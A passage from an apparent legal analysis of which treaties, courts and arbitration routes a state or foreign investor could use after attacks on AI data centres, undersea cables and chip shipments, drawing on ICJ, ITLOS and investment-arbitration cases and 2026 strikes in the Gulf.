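The best substitute is Article 3(c), which forbids military and other state aircraft from flying over another state's territory without permission. A Shahed 136 has wings and an engine, so it fits ICAO's usual definition of an aircraft as a machine that gets its support from the air, but a ballistic missile does not. The UAE could complain to the Council that Iranian drones had entered its airspace without permission. It would then have to argue that Iran owed reparation for the destroyed data centres because of the illegal flights. That argument is strained, and no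 Council decision seems to support it. The article also would not help against a saboteur who launched a small drone from a van outside the fence, because that drone would not cross a border.

Iran could not defeat the complaint just by pointing out that it was part of a larger conflict. In 2020 the ICJ rejected a similar objection from the UAE and three other Arab states that had closed their airspace to Qatar. They said the real dispute concerned Qatar's support for terrorism, but the Court held that the ICAO Council could hear the aviation part.

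Article 89 is a more serious obstacle because it provides that, in case of war, the convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of the states concerned, whether they are fighting or neutral. Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia argues that Article 89 makes the convention inapplicable during armed conflict, so the Council had no jurisdiction. Russia also disputes the evidence and the attribution of the attack. *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) examines whether a state can rely on the article in a war it started. If the judges accept Russia's argument, the UAE's complaint would probably fail as well, since Iran sent its drones during a war. A drone raid in peacetime would not raise this problem.

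Iran is already a party to such proceedings. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom complained to the Council about the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down near Tehran in January 2020. Iran then appealed against a Council decision of 17 March 2025, according to the ICJ's *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom* (2025).

The Montreal Convention of 1971 deals with sabotage of civil aviation. Its offences include destroying air navigation facilities if this is likely to endanger aircraft in flight, so a strike on a data centre could be covered only if something like air traffic control depended on the centre. The convention's court clause sets out the same steps as those in the terrorism conventions. The United States has not opted out of the clause, and in 1998 the ICJ accepted jurisdiction under it in Libya's case against the United States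 over the Lockerbie bombing.

Suppose an American missile hit a server building in Tehran and air traffic controllers lost their screens while airliners were overhead. Iran could try to sue under the Montreal Convention, which has no general exclusion for armed forces. The United States would reply that the convention concerns crimes by individuals, not military operations. This issue arose in the case Iran brought after an American warship shot down its airliner in 1988, but the two states settled in 1996 before the judges ruled on it.

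### A data centre beside a reactor

AI companies have begun putting data centres next to nuclear power stations. In 2024 Amazon bought a data centre campus beside the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. An attack on such a site might come under the 1980 convention on the protection of nuclear material. An amendment that took effect in 2016 extended the convention to nuclear facilities.

The amended convention makes it an offence to attack a nuclear facility, or to interfere with its operation, if the attacker intends or knows that radiation is likely to cause serious harm. A server hall next door is not a nuclear facility, because it holds no nuclear material. A bomb there could still interfere with the reactor if it cut the outside power to the cooling pumps. But reactors have backup generators, so the claimant would struggle to show that the attacker knew a release was likely. If the reactor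 shut down safely, there would be no offence.

The amendment also copies the Terrorist Bombings Convention's exclusion for armed forces, so the realistic cases are again attacks by saboteurs or proxies. If consultations fail, either state may take the dispute to arbitration or the ICJ, unless one of them has opted out. The underlying convention would not help against Iran, which has never joined it.

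### Why a wrecked building is seldom genocide or racial discrimination

The Genocide Convention requires no negotiation before a lawsuit, and Russia, Israel and Iran have all accepted its court clause. But genocide means killing or certain other acts against members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, with intent to destroy the group. Destroying buildings is not one of the listed acts, so a strike on servers could qualify only in an extreme case, such as when it is part of a campaign to kill a whole people by cutting them off from hospitals and clean water.

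Ukraine tried another way of using the Genocide Convention after President Putin justified the 2022 invasion partly as a response to alleged genocide by Ukraine in its eastern Donbas region. Ukraine sued on 26 February, two days after the invasion began, and asked the Court to declare that it had committed no genocide there. It argued that Russia had abused the convention by using a false accusation as a pretext for war.

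On 16 March 2022 the judges ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. They can make such an order before deciding whether they have jurisdiction, and they later found that they lacked it over most of the case. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 2 February 2024* (2024), they held by twelve votes to four that they could not decide whether the invasion was lawful. Even if Russia had invoked the Genocide Convention in bad faith, that would not breach its duties to prevent and punish genocide. Other rules of international law limit a state's use of force, and the convention does not give the Court jurisdiction over them.

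The judges agreed to decide whether there was credible evidence that Ukraine had committed genocide. In her separate opinion, President Donoghue regretted that the case therefore examined only Ukraine's conduct. On 5 December 2025, the Court voted eleven to four to admit eight Russian counter-claims, and the case will run into 2027, according to *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v. Russia Genocide Case* (Ruseishvili and Solomakha, 2026).

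The ruling leaves the victim of a strike a limited way to bring a case. If Iran bombed an Israeli data centre and said that the centre's software was helping to commit genocide in Gaza, Israel could ask the Court to declare that Israel had committed no genocide, but it could not obtain a ruling on the bombing. Israel might also prefer not to file, because a case about its own conduct would invite Iranian counter-claims.

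The racial discrimination convention is harder still to use. In Ukraine's case, the court accepted that Russian measures had hit Crimean Tatars especially hard, but rejected almost every claim because Ukraine had not proved that Russia targeted people for their ethnic origin rather than their politics. Several judges found that distinction artificial. Ukraine won only on the loss of schooling in Ukrainian. A state suing over a strike on servers would have even more trouble proving ethnic targeting, because an attacker usually chooses servers for what they compute or whom they serve.

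The UAE and Iran have both accepted the court clause in the convention on racial discrimination, so the UAE could get a hearing on jurisdiction, but it would probably lose at that stage. In 2021 the ICJ dismissed Qatar's case against the UAE because "national origin" in the convention does not mean current nationality. The UAE therefore could not argue that an attack on a building in the Emirates was in itself discrimination by Iran.

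### The telecommunication union's protocol

Members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and network standards, can also join an optional protocol that provides for compulsory arbitration of disputes between its parties. The protocol does not involve the ICJ.

The International Telecommunication Union's rules contain little that a struck state could use. Members must protect telecommunication installations within their own jurisdiction and must not cause harmful interference to other members' radio services. Jamming a data centre's satellite link might breach the rule on interference, but bombing the building would not. The union's constitution leaves members free to run their military radio installations, with only a qualified duty to limit interference.

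### Which AI powers accept each court clause

The first row of this table comes from the United Nations' list of declarations. The other rows include only some of the states that matter most to AI.

| Convention | Opted out of the court clause | Accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist Bombings | United States, China, India, Israel, UAE, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Qatar | Russia, United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea |
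| Terrorism Financing | United States, China, Israel | Russia, United Kingdom, Germany, Japan |
| Chicago (aviation) | None, as it allows no opt-out | All 193 members |
| Montreal (aviation sabotage) | China | United States, United Kingdom, Iran |
| Nuclear material | China, India | United Kingdom, Japan |
| Genocide | United States, China, India, UAE, Bahrain | Russia, Israel, Iran, United Kingdom, Germany |
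| Racial discrimination | United States, China, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain | Russia, Iran, UAE, Japan |

Russia is much easier to sue under these conventions than the United States or China. Soviet governments routinely excluded the Court's jurisdiction when they joined multilateral treaties, but the Soviet Union changed this policy in 1989, as Mälksoo recounts. Georgia and Ukraine could not have sued Russia if the Soviet reservations had remained in place. Of the conventions in this table, a struck state could use only the Chicago Convention against China, and it could sue under it only if a Chinese drone had crossed its border.

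Reciprocity applies to these opt-outs too, so the UAE cannot use the Terrorist Bombings Convention's court clause against anyone while its reservation stands. Under Article 20, it can withdraw the reservation at any time by notifying the UN Secretary-General. It could then bring a claim against Russia if arsonists working from Russian territory burned down a data centre in Dubai, but it still could not use the clause against Iran, which has never joined the convention.

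## Arbitration under the law of the sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) has about 170 parties. The United States and China have opted out of compulsory settlement under the terrorism conventions, but UNCLOS lets its parties exclude only certain kinds of dispute. Other parties can therefore in principle sue both China and Russia under UNCLOS. But the claimant must show that the attacker broke a rule about the sea, which limits this route to cables, ships and offshore facilities. China and Russia have also excluded disputes about military activities.

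### How a case starts

Suppose a Chinese coast guard ship wrecks an underwater data centre off Japan. Article 283 requires Japan to first exchange views with China about how to settle the dispute. The exchange can be brief. In 2019 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a standing court in Hamburg, provisionally accepted that Ukraine had met this requirement by giving Russia ten days to discuss three detained ships. If the two sides do not settle, Article 286 lets Japan start a binding procedure without further agreement from China.

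Under Article 287, a state may choose ITLOS, the ICJ, arbitration under Annex VII to the Convention, or special arbitration on technical subjects such as fisheries. If the two states have not accepted the same procedure, the case goes to Annex VII arbitration unless they agree otherwise, as ITLOS's *Declarations of States Parties* explains. Neither Japan nor China has chosen a procedure, so Japan would use Annex VII. Under Article 282, if both states have accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in declarations that cover the dispute, the case goes to the ICJ instead, though some declarations exclude disputes about the sea.

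An Annex VII tribunal has five members. Japan names one when it sends its claim, and China then has 30 days to name another. The two governments have 60 days to agree on the other three. If either step fails, Japan can ask the President of ITLOS to make the appointments, so China cannot stop the case by ignoring it. China refused to take part in the case that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea in 2013, and the tribunal still issued its award in 2016. Before ruling against an absent respondent, the arbitrators must satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is sound.

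The same rule applied in 2026. Russia did not replace an arbitrator who had withdrawn from Ukraine's case over the detained ships, so the President of ITLOS filled the seat on 24 July, according to ITLOS's *New Arbitrator Appointed in the Arbitral Proceedings Instituted by Ukraine* (2026).

While the tribunal is being formed, a claimant can ask ITLOS for provisional measures. ITLOS can order them if the case is urgent and the future tribunal appears to have jurisdiction. Ukraine obtained such an order against Russia less than eight weeks after starting its case. Final awards take much longer. Another Ukrainian case against Russia, about coastal rights around Crimea, began in September 2016 and ended in April 2026.

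### Why a building on land falls outside

Under Article 288, a tribunal may decide only disputes about the interpretation or application of the Convention. Even an attack on property at sea can fall outside that limit. In the coastal rights case, Ukraine complained that Russia had seized two of its drilling rigs in the waters off Crimea. The arbitrators found they could not rule on the seizure because the Convention gave them no power over the transfer of the rigs' ownership. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Award* (2026), they could rule on whether Russia had been entitled to put the rigs on its own shipping register, since the Convention has rules on the nationality of ships, but Ukraine lost on that point.

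A data centre on land has a weaker connection to the Convention than a drilling rig. If a Chinese warship in the Pacific fired a missile at a data centre in Osaka, Japan could cite Article 301, which tells states to refrain from force when they exercise their rights under the Convention. But the tribunal would ask what the dispute was really about. In 2015 another Annex VII tribunal refused to decide whether Britain was the coastal state of the Chagos Islands, because the real dispute was over who owned the islands. Japan's real complaint would be that its territory had been bombed, and that complaint would be the same if the missile had been fired from land.

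Japan would have a better argument if the warship had fired from within Japan's territorial sea, the belt of up to 12 nautical miles off its coast where it is sovereign. Foreign ships may pass through that belt only if their passage is "innocent", and Article 19 lists the use of force and the launching of military devices among the acts that make passage not innocent. The tribunal might then treat the dispute over the ship's passage as one about the Convention. It would still have reason to leave the destroyed building out of the case, and China's military exclusion would probably end the case anyway.

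Iran's drones crossed the Gulf to reach the UAE in 2026. That does not help the UAE bring a claim under the Convention, because the data centres were on land and neither country has ratified the Convention.

### AI infrastructure at sea

Submarine cables are the most important AI-related target that the Convention covers. They carry about 95 per cent of international data traffic, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). Every state may lay and operate cables on the high seas and in other states' exclusive economic zones (EEZs), the areas up to 200 nautical miles from shore where coastal states control fishing, drilling and most construction. Article 297 confirms that claims about interference with this freedom can go to compulsory settlement. The station where a cable comes ashore is on land, so an attack there would fall outside the Convention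 even if it cut off the same traffic.

Most underwater data centres are close to the coast. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel cylinder off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander has sunk server modules off Hainan. If such a facility is in the territorial sea, the struck state would have to rely mainly on the rules of innocent passage, which a ship breaks if it deliberately interferes with the coastal state's communications or installations. The state has a stronger claim if the facility is further out, in the EEZ, because Article 60 gives it exclusive jurisdiction over installations used for economic purposes and lets it declare a safety zone of up to 500 metres around them, which all ships must respect.

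In the closest precedent, Surinamese patrol boats in June 2000 ordered an oil rig working under a licence from Guyana to leave disputed waters or face the consequences. In 2007 an Annex VII tribunal held that this was an unlawful threat of force, relying on the UN Charter as well as the Convention. A state whose offshore data centre was attacked could make the same argument. Later tribunals have been more cautious. In 2015 the arbitrators in a case about the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship that Russia had seized, said their power to apply other rules of international law did not extend their jurisdiction.

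A floating data centre may be a ship or an installation, depending on its design and registration. If it is a ship, its flag state can complain when a foreign navy boards it on the high seas. If it is a barge moored in a port, it lies in internal waters, about which the Convention has few rules. In the 2026 award on coastal rights, the tribunal held that disputes in internal waters can still concern the Convention, and accepted jurisdiction over navigation and pollution there. The state attacked could therefore complain that the strike had spilled diesel from the barge's generators into the harbour. The spill would have to be serious, since Ukraine's claim over a very small spill near Sevastopol failed.

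Ships carrying AI chips are easier to classify. ITLOS treats a ship, its crew and its cargo as a unit, so the flag state can claim for all of them. In May 2026 the Marshall Islands won more than €14 million from Equatorial Guinea over the seizure of an oil tanker and its multinational crew, the largest sum ITLOS has awarded, according to *ITLOS Ruling* (Smith, 2026). If a navy unlawfully seized a Marshall Islands ship carrying Taiwanese chips, the Marshall Islands could sue, but Taiwan could not, because it is not a party to the convention. Most advanced chips travel by air, though, so a ship is more likely to carry heavier equipment such as transformers and cooling units.

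### Who has excluded military activities

Article 298(1)(b) lets a state exclude from arbitration "disputes concerning military activities", including military activities by government ships and aircraft in non-commercial service. A state can also exclude disputes about law enforcement, but only if they concern fisheries or marine research. An attacker therefore wants the tribunal to classify its operation as military, while the victim usually wants it classified as law enforcement or something else.

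The exclusions below come from ITLOS's *Declarations made by States Parties under article 298*.

| State | Party to UNCLOS? | Has it excluded military activities? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea, Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark, Norway | Yes | Only from Annex VII arbitration |
| Japan | Yes | No |
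| India | Yes | No, but it has reserved the right to do so |
| Bahrain | Yes | No |
| Iran, UAE | No; both signed in 1982 but have not ratified | Not applicable |
| United States, Israel | No; neither has signed | Not applicable |

Of the states in this table, only Japan, India and Bahrain are fully open to an Annex VII claim over a military attack at sea. They could still exclude such claims after an attack, because Article 298 lets a state make its declaration at any time. Kenya made its declaration on the day it withdrew its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. As under the optional clause, a later exclusion does not affect a claim that the attacked state has already filed.

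Reciprocity also applies under Article 298(3), so France, which has excluded disputes over military activities, could not sue Japan over a military attack on a French cable ship unless Japan agreed. France could withdraw its exclusion first, but other states could then sue it. After Ghana detained an Argentine naval ship, Argentina withdrew part of its military exclusion in October 2012, with immediate effect, and sued Ghana within days. ITLOS ordered the ship's release that December.

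China, Russia, Britain, France and South Korea have also excluded disputes that the UN Security Council is dealing with. A victim that takes an attack to the Council might therefore lose access to arbitration, even if the attack was not military.

### Where tribunals draw the line

In 1999 the Philippines ran an old warship aground on Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, and stationed marines on board. Chinese government ships later tried to stop the Philippines from resupplying them. The Philippines asked an Annex VII tribunal to rule that China had unlawfully interfered with navigation and endangered the marines. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016) called this a "quintessentially military situation", and the tribunal declined jurisdiction. The military activities exception applied even though China had used coast guard and other government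 ships alongside its navy.

The same tribunal did rule on China's construction of artificial islands, although many observers expected China to use them as bases. China had repeatedly insisted, at the highest level, that the work was civilian, and the arbitrators would not contradict it by calling the work military. A government that publicly describes an operation as civilian may therefore lose the exception.

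Ukraine's case over the detained ships was harder. On 25 November 2018, Russian vessels blocked three Ukrainian naval ships heading for the Kerch Strait, which leads to the Sea of Azov. After a stand-off of about eight hours, the Ukrainians turned back. The Russians ordered them to stop, opened fire, boarded the ships and arrested the 24 men on board. Russia then prosecuted the men for crossing its border illegally.

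In its order of 25 May 2019, ITLOS said the question required an "objective evaluation" of what had happened. Neither the presence of warships nor the labels the two governments used decided the matter. The judges thought the dispute was mainly about the right to pass through the strait, and that Russia had used force to enforce its rules there. The exception therefore did not appear to apply. The judges voted 19 to 1, according to the CML CMI Database, to order Russia to release the ships and men.

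The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Preliminary Objections of the Russian Federation* (2022) used the same test but reached a different answer about part of the incident. It held that the stand-off was military, so the arbitrators had no jurisdiction over it. The Ukrainian ships had orders to sail covertly, one of them had raised its guns, and Russia had sent military helicopters and a ship from its Black Sea Fleet. The arbitrators also noted that Ukraine had called the incident an act of aggression at the Security Council the next day, and had asked Russia to treat the men as prisoners of war. The wording of a struck state's first protest could therefore affect whether a tribunal has jurisdiction.

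The arbitrators have jurisdiction over the detention and prosecution, which were not military because Russia had put the men through its ordinary criminal process. They postponed a decision on the chase and the boarding because they could not yet tell when the military activities had ended. If a navy seized a ship carrying chips and a civilian court then confiscated the cargo, the flag state might similarly be able to challenge the confiscation but not the seizure.

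The case is still pending. The arbitrators planned to hear the merits on 8 and 9 January 2026, but postponed the hearing when the Russian member withdrew because of ill health, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Postponement of Hearing on the Merits* (2026). His replacement withdrew in June, which led to the July appointment. Only two of the five arbitrators who will now decide on the boarding took part in the 2022 award.

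### A cable cut by a merchant ship

Suppose a Russian intelligence officer orders the captain of a Russian-flagged cargo ship to drag the ship's anchor across a data cable between Finland and Germany. The ship cuts the cable in Finland's EEZ. The cable serves a data centre in northern Finland where a company is training an AI model. Finland and Russia are both parties to UNCLOS. Russia has excluded disputes over military activities from compulsory arbitration, while Finland has made no exclusions.

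Finland can argue that Russia, by ordering the cut, violated the freedom to operate cables and its duty to have due regard for other states' rights at sea. Article 113 deals with broken cables but is a weaker basis for the claim, because it only requires each state to make it a crime for its ships to break them deliberately or through culpable negligence. Finland should also bring a claim under Article 94, which obliges Russia to control ships flying its flag and to investigate when another state reports that it has failed to do so.

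Russia would argue that the order to cut the cable was a military activity. Navies have long cut cables, and Abuwasel recounts how American forces cut a British company's lines during the 1898 war with Spain. The American government would probably agree with Russia. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. has resolved the ambiguity in military activities exemption clause* quotes draft terms for joining the Convention under which each state alone would decide which of its activities were military. The State Department also counts intelligence activities at sea as military. But the United States never joined, and the tribunals of 2016 and 2022 decided for themselves whether the activities in dispute were military.

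Finland would reply that the 2022 award describes military activities as those that military vessels would undertake, or government vessels "carrying out military functions", and that a privately owned cargo ship is neither. Russia would also probably deny having given the order, which would make it awkward to claim that the order was military. Finland's claim might still fail, because arbitrators can apply the exception even if the respondent does not rely on it. To prove that Russia directed the ship, Finland may also have to produce evidence pointing to Russian military intelligence, which could support applying the exception.

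The exception probably does not apply if a civilian agency gave the order in peacetime. If the order came from the navy or the GRU, the answer is uncertain, because no tribunal has ruled on a merchant ship secretly working for a state. In either case, a tribunal should still be able to hear the claim that Russia failed to control and investigate the ship, since those are a flag state's ordinary duties. But that claim might produce only a declaration, as Ukraine's environmental claims did in 2026.

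Germany could also sue, because the cable served its traffic too. Neither the company training the model nor a private owner of the cable could sue, although Finland might claim for a Finnish owner's repair costs. The United States could not do the same for an American owner, because it is not a party to the convention. Damages for the delay to the training run would be hard to establish, because the computation takes place inside the data centre and operators can often send traffic through other cables.

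If the ship flew another country's flag, Finland could sue the flag state for failing to control it, and could sue Russia separately if it could prove that Russia was behind the damage. The *Eagle S*, which damaged five cables in Finland's EEZ on 25 December 2024, was registered in the Cook Islands, a party to the convention that has not excluded disputes over military activities.

Finland prosecuted the captain and two crew members of the *Eagle S* instead. A Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025 because Article 97 of UNCLOS lets only the flag state or the accused person's own state prosecute over an "incident of navigation". The Court of Appeal mostly overturned that decision on 27 August 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026). A prosecution can give investigators the evidence they need to link a ship to a government. But a flag state that objects to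 the arrest of its ship can bring its own claim against the coastal state under UNCLOS, as the Marshall Islands did.

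## Investment treaties and foreign-owned data centres

The routes described so far all require a government to bring the case. Under an investment treaty, the foreign owner of a data centre can usually start arbitration itself, but normally only against the host state, which is also a victim of the attack, and not against the attacking state.

### What a host state promises

Most investment treaties promise foreign investors "full protection and security". According to Schreuer's *Full Protection and Security*, tribunals generally agree that this requires only reasonable care ("due diligence") and does not make the host state liable for all harm. The host state's own forces must not damage the investment, and the state must take reasonable care to stop others from doing so.

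Many treaties also have a war-loss clause. The basic version requires the host state to compensate foreign investors for war damage on the same terms as its own companies, so if it pays nobody, it owes the investor nothing. Some treaties go further and require full compensation when the host's forces requisition an investment or destroy it unnecessarily. According to Aceris Law's account of a panel discussion, even these extended clauses do not cover damage by rebels or foreign forces.

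Most tribunals have rejected host states' argument that a war-loss clause replaces the duty of care in wartime. The states' reading would leave the owner of a bombed data centre with almost nothing.

### A shrimp farm in Sri Lanka

On 28 January 1987, Sri Lankan security forces launched an operation against Tamil Tiger rebels near the town of Batticaloa. During the operation, someone destroyed a shrimp farm owned by Serendib Seafoods. Asian Agricultural Products (AAPL), a Hong Kong company that held about 48 per cent of Serendib's ordinary shares, claimed about $8 million from Sri Lanka under its investment treaty with Britain, which then covered Hong Kong. The case went to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body. It was the first ICSID case based only on a treaty, without an arbitration agreement between the investor and the state.

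In ICSID's *Asian Agricultural Products Ltd. (AAPL) v. Republic of Sri Lanka* (1990), AAPL first argued that Sri Lanka had in effect insured the farm by promising full protection. The arbitrators replied that they knew of no case in which such words had created strict liability.

AAPL also relied on the treaty's extended war-loss clause, which required it to prove that government forces had destroyed the farm, that they had done so outside combat, and that the destruction was unnecessary. It proved none of these. Neither side could show who had destroyed the buildings, although the security forces had controlled the area for the following two weeks.

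The claim succeeded only because of the duty of care. Ten days before the attack, Serendib's managing director had met the senior security officer for the area and offered to dismiss any employee the authorities distrusted. The officer said he had no such concerns. The government later defended the raid by saying that rebels had been using the farm with the management's help. Two of the three arbitrators held that, if the government believed this, it should have tried to get the suspects off the farm before attacking, and that it breached the treaty by not doing so.

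The majority awarded AAPL $460,000 plus interest for its share of the physical assets. They awarded nothing for lost profits because Serendib had made its first exports that same month. The third arbitrator, Samuel Asante, dissented. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *20 years of investment treaty jurisprudence* (2010), he thought AAPL had not shown that Sri Lankan forces caused the damage, and would have capped any compensation at the $300,000 it had invested.

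AAPL won without proving who had destroyed its property, which is somewhat encouraging for the owner of a data centre. But Sri Lanka neglected an easy precaution in an operation that its own forces had planned, whereas a host state does not choose the time or place of a foreign missile strike.

### Two looted camps in Libya

Cengiz, a Turkish construction company, was building roads, pipes and other infrastructure in southern Libya when the revolution began in February 2011. That August, army units and militias, joined by armed civilians, looted the two large camps where Cengiz kept its equipment. Raiders returned to one camp in 2013, and a government-controlled militia took it over in 2014. Cengiz claimed $302.6 million under the investment treaty between Turkey and Libya.

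Arbitrators appointed under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation in Paris, decided the case in November 2018. In the ICC's *Final Award*, they rejected Libya's argument that the war-loss clause displaced the duty of care. They reasoned that a specific rule overrides a general one only when both deal with the same subject, and these do not. The duty of care requires the state to protect investments, while the war-loss clause bars it from discriminating if it compensates people for war losses. A tribunal in a case against Algeria had decided the opposite, but under a treaty that put both promises in the same article.

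Libya was responsible for the looting by its own soldiers. It was also responsible for the militias, because they had fought for the side that became the government. In judging the raids by civilians, the arbitrators measured reasonable care against Libya's resources and the state of the country. They accepted that Libya could not have protected some 1,400 workers travelling between scattered building sites. But it could have posted guards at two camps worth almost $90 million, and it sent none. A Libyan agency had also made matters worse by urging Cengiz to keep working.

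Cengiz received $51.2 million. As in Sri Lanka, the arbitrators refused to base compensation on a forecast of profits, because the company's Libyan business had no financial record. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the award in May 2021.

UNCTAD's *Libya*, a list of cases kept by the UN's trade and development body, shows that other companies that lost property or abandoned projects in Libya have had very different results.

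| Investor | Claimed | Awarded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cengiz (2018) | $302.6 million | $51.2 million | Libya breached its duty to protect the investment |
| Tekfen and TML (2020) | $94.1 million | Nothing | The arbitrators dismissed every claim, with one dissent |
| Strabag (2020) | $80 million | $84 million | Libya breached the war-loss clause and a promise to honour its commitments |
| Güriş (2021) | $133.7 million | Nothing | Libya breached its duty to protect the investment, but the arbitrators awarded no damages |

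*Strabag SE v Libya* shows that a war-loss clause can be worth a great deal to an investor when the host state's own forces cause the loss. One question in the case, brought by an Austrian company, was whether an investor can claim for property that forces loyal to the regime had requisitioned. Such a claim would help a cloud company whose servers the host's army took over in an emergency, but not one whose servers a foreign state had bombed.

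### Could Amazon claim against Bahrain?

The United States and Bahrain signed an investment treaty in 1999, and it took effect in May 2001. Article 4, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Investment Treaty with Bahrain* (2000), requires Bahrain to treat American investors as well as anyone else in any measure it takes on war losses. Bahrain must pay full compensation only for what its own forces requisition or needlessly destroy.

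The law lecturer Angelica Rutherford concludes from this that Bahrain does not automatically owe Amazon compensation for the 2026 strikes (*Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War*, Leeds Beckett University). But if Bahrain compensated local companies and refused Amazon, Amazon could go to arbitration. For example, if the government paid the telecoms company Batelco to rebuild its headquarters but paid nothing for Amazon's equipment inside, Amazon could demand equal treatment.

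Rutherford is right about Article 4, but she does not apply the treaty's other main protection to the strikes. Article 2(3) requires Bahrain to provide "full protection and security" "at all times", which is hard to reconcile with an exception for war. This duty is in a separate article from the war-loss clause, as it was in the treaty between Turkey and Libya, so a tribunal that followed the Cengiz award would ask whether Bahrain had taken reasonable care. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), by four lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown, also lists failure to protect a site against a foreign belligerent among the possible grounds for a claim against a host state.

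The answer probably depends on which strike Amazon complains about. On 1 March, when the war was a day old, Bahrain could expect missiles because it hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, but it had little reason to expect an attack on a data centre. A tribunal would probably not hold that Bahrain should already have been guarding one with air defences.

By April, Bahrain had far more warning. The Revolutionary Guards had claimed responsibility for the March strikes, and Iranian news agencies had listed regional sites as "enemy technology infrastructure", as Hickey and colleagues recount. At the start of April the Guards threatened American companies. Iran hit Amazon's operations in Bahrain the next day, according to Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026). In July the Guards said they had struck an Amazon data centre there again, in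 retaliation for American attacks on a nuclear plant under construction. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation of this on Amazon's status page.

But a state can foresee an attack and still be unable to stop it. A few guards could have deterred looters in Libya, whereas stopping a missile takes an interceptor. Bahrain is a small state that also had cities, oil plants and military bases to defend, and the Libyan award suggests that a tribunal would not expect it to protect everything. Bahrain could also point out that its civil defence crews put out a fire at a company's site after the April attack.

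Amazon would do better to look for a simple precaution that Bahrain neglected, as AAPL did. It would have a fairly strong claim if officials knew that a particular building was a target and did not warn the company, or if regulators had refused to let banks move their data abroad, which would resemble Libya's pressure on Cengiz to keep working. It would also help Amazon if Bahrain had protected a similar local company and left Amazon's site exposed. Amazon would still have to show that better care would have reduced the damage. No public evidence shows that Bahrain did any of these things, so Rutherford is probably right that Bahrain owes nothing, at least for the first strike, although the duty of care gives Amazon a claim that it would not have under Article 4 alone.

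RUSI blamed falling debris for the damage on 1 March. If some of that debris came from a Bahraini interceptor, Amazon could also argue that Bahrain's own forces had caused the destruction. The argument would probably fail, because shooting down an incoming drone is a very clear case of military necessity. Amazon would also have to prove that the interceptor was Bahraini and not American, since American forces operate in Bahrain too.

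The procedure, at least, would be simple. Bahrain has already consented to arbitration, and an American investor may start a case at ICSID or under other rules 90 days after a dispute arises. Bahrain could not argue that an insurance payout reduced its liability. It also could not avoid a claim by ending the treaty, because that takes a year's notice and existing investments stay protected for ten years afterwards.

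The treaty's definition of investment covers leases, contractual rights, movable property and trade secrets as well as buildings. An American AI developer that rented a hall in a Bahraini company's data centre and installed its own servers would have a good argument that it had made an investment there. A customer in the United States that only bought computing time from the Bahraini company probably would not, because the State Department's commentary excludes claims that arise solely from trade.

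Compensation would depend partly on the age of the business. Amazon opened its Bahrain data centres to customers in 2019, so it could show several years of sales. A company whose new AI facility had sold nothing yet would be in much the same position as the shrimp farm's owner. It might recover the cost of its servers, but probably not the profits it expected from a model it was still training.

### The UAE and ownership through a third country

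The United States has no investment treaty with the UAE. Rutherford notes that the two countries' 2004 framework agreement on trade and investment gives investors no substantive protection. If an American parent company owns the UAE sites directly, it therefore has no treaty claim against the UAE.

That could change if the parent owns the site through a company in another country. Many treaties count any company incorporated in a member state as that state's investor, whoever ultimately owns it. If an American cloud company owned a data centre in Dubai through a British subsidiary, the subsidiary might be able to claim under Britain's 1992 treaty with the UAE.

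The owner might also be able to bring a claim through a subsidiary in Bahrain. The Bahrain–UAE investment treaty includes a war-loss clause, according to HSF Kramer's *Bahrain-UAE BIT*. It also contains a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles investors to treatment as good as any other country's investors receive. But that clause does not extend to better arbitration terms in other treaties, so the Bahraini company would have to use this treaty's procedure. It would also need to check that the treaty was in force.

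The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 mainly Muslim states, has an investment agreement too. Companies from the UAE have used it to sue Libya, so the UAE is presumably open to claims by investors from other members. Among the cases UNCTAD lists under the agreement, the Paris Court of Appeal annulled a partial award in one case in 2021, but the Swiss Federal Tribunal upheld a $73.8 million award in another in June 2025.

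Some investment treaties let a host state refuse protection to shell companies. Under Article 12 of the treaty between the United States and Bahrain, for instance, either state may refuse protection to a company owned by nationals of a third country if the company has no substantial business where it is incorporated. A Chinese firm therefore could not count on protecting a data centre in Bahrain by registering a shell company in Delaware.

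The owner also has to place the data centre under a company protected by the treaty before the dispute is foreseeable. The tobacco company Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and then sued under Hong Kong's treaty with Australia. In 2015 the arbitrators refused to hear the case because they considered it an abuse of the treaty. A cloud company that moved its Dubai site to a British subsidiary after the March strikes would face the same objection if it sued over those strikes, and perhaps over later ones, because Iran had announced that it would continue its attacks.

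### When the host pleads its own security

A host state can also defend itself with an essential security clause, and two cases against India show how much the clause's wording matters. In 2005 Devas, an Indian company, agreed to lease capacity on two satellites from the commercial arm of India's space agency. India cancelled the deal in 2011, saying it needed the radio frequencies for its armed forces and other public purposes. Devas's foreign shareholders brought separate arbitrations under different treaties.

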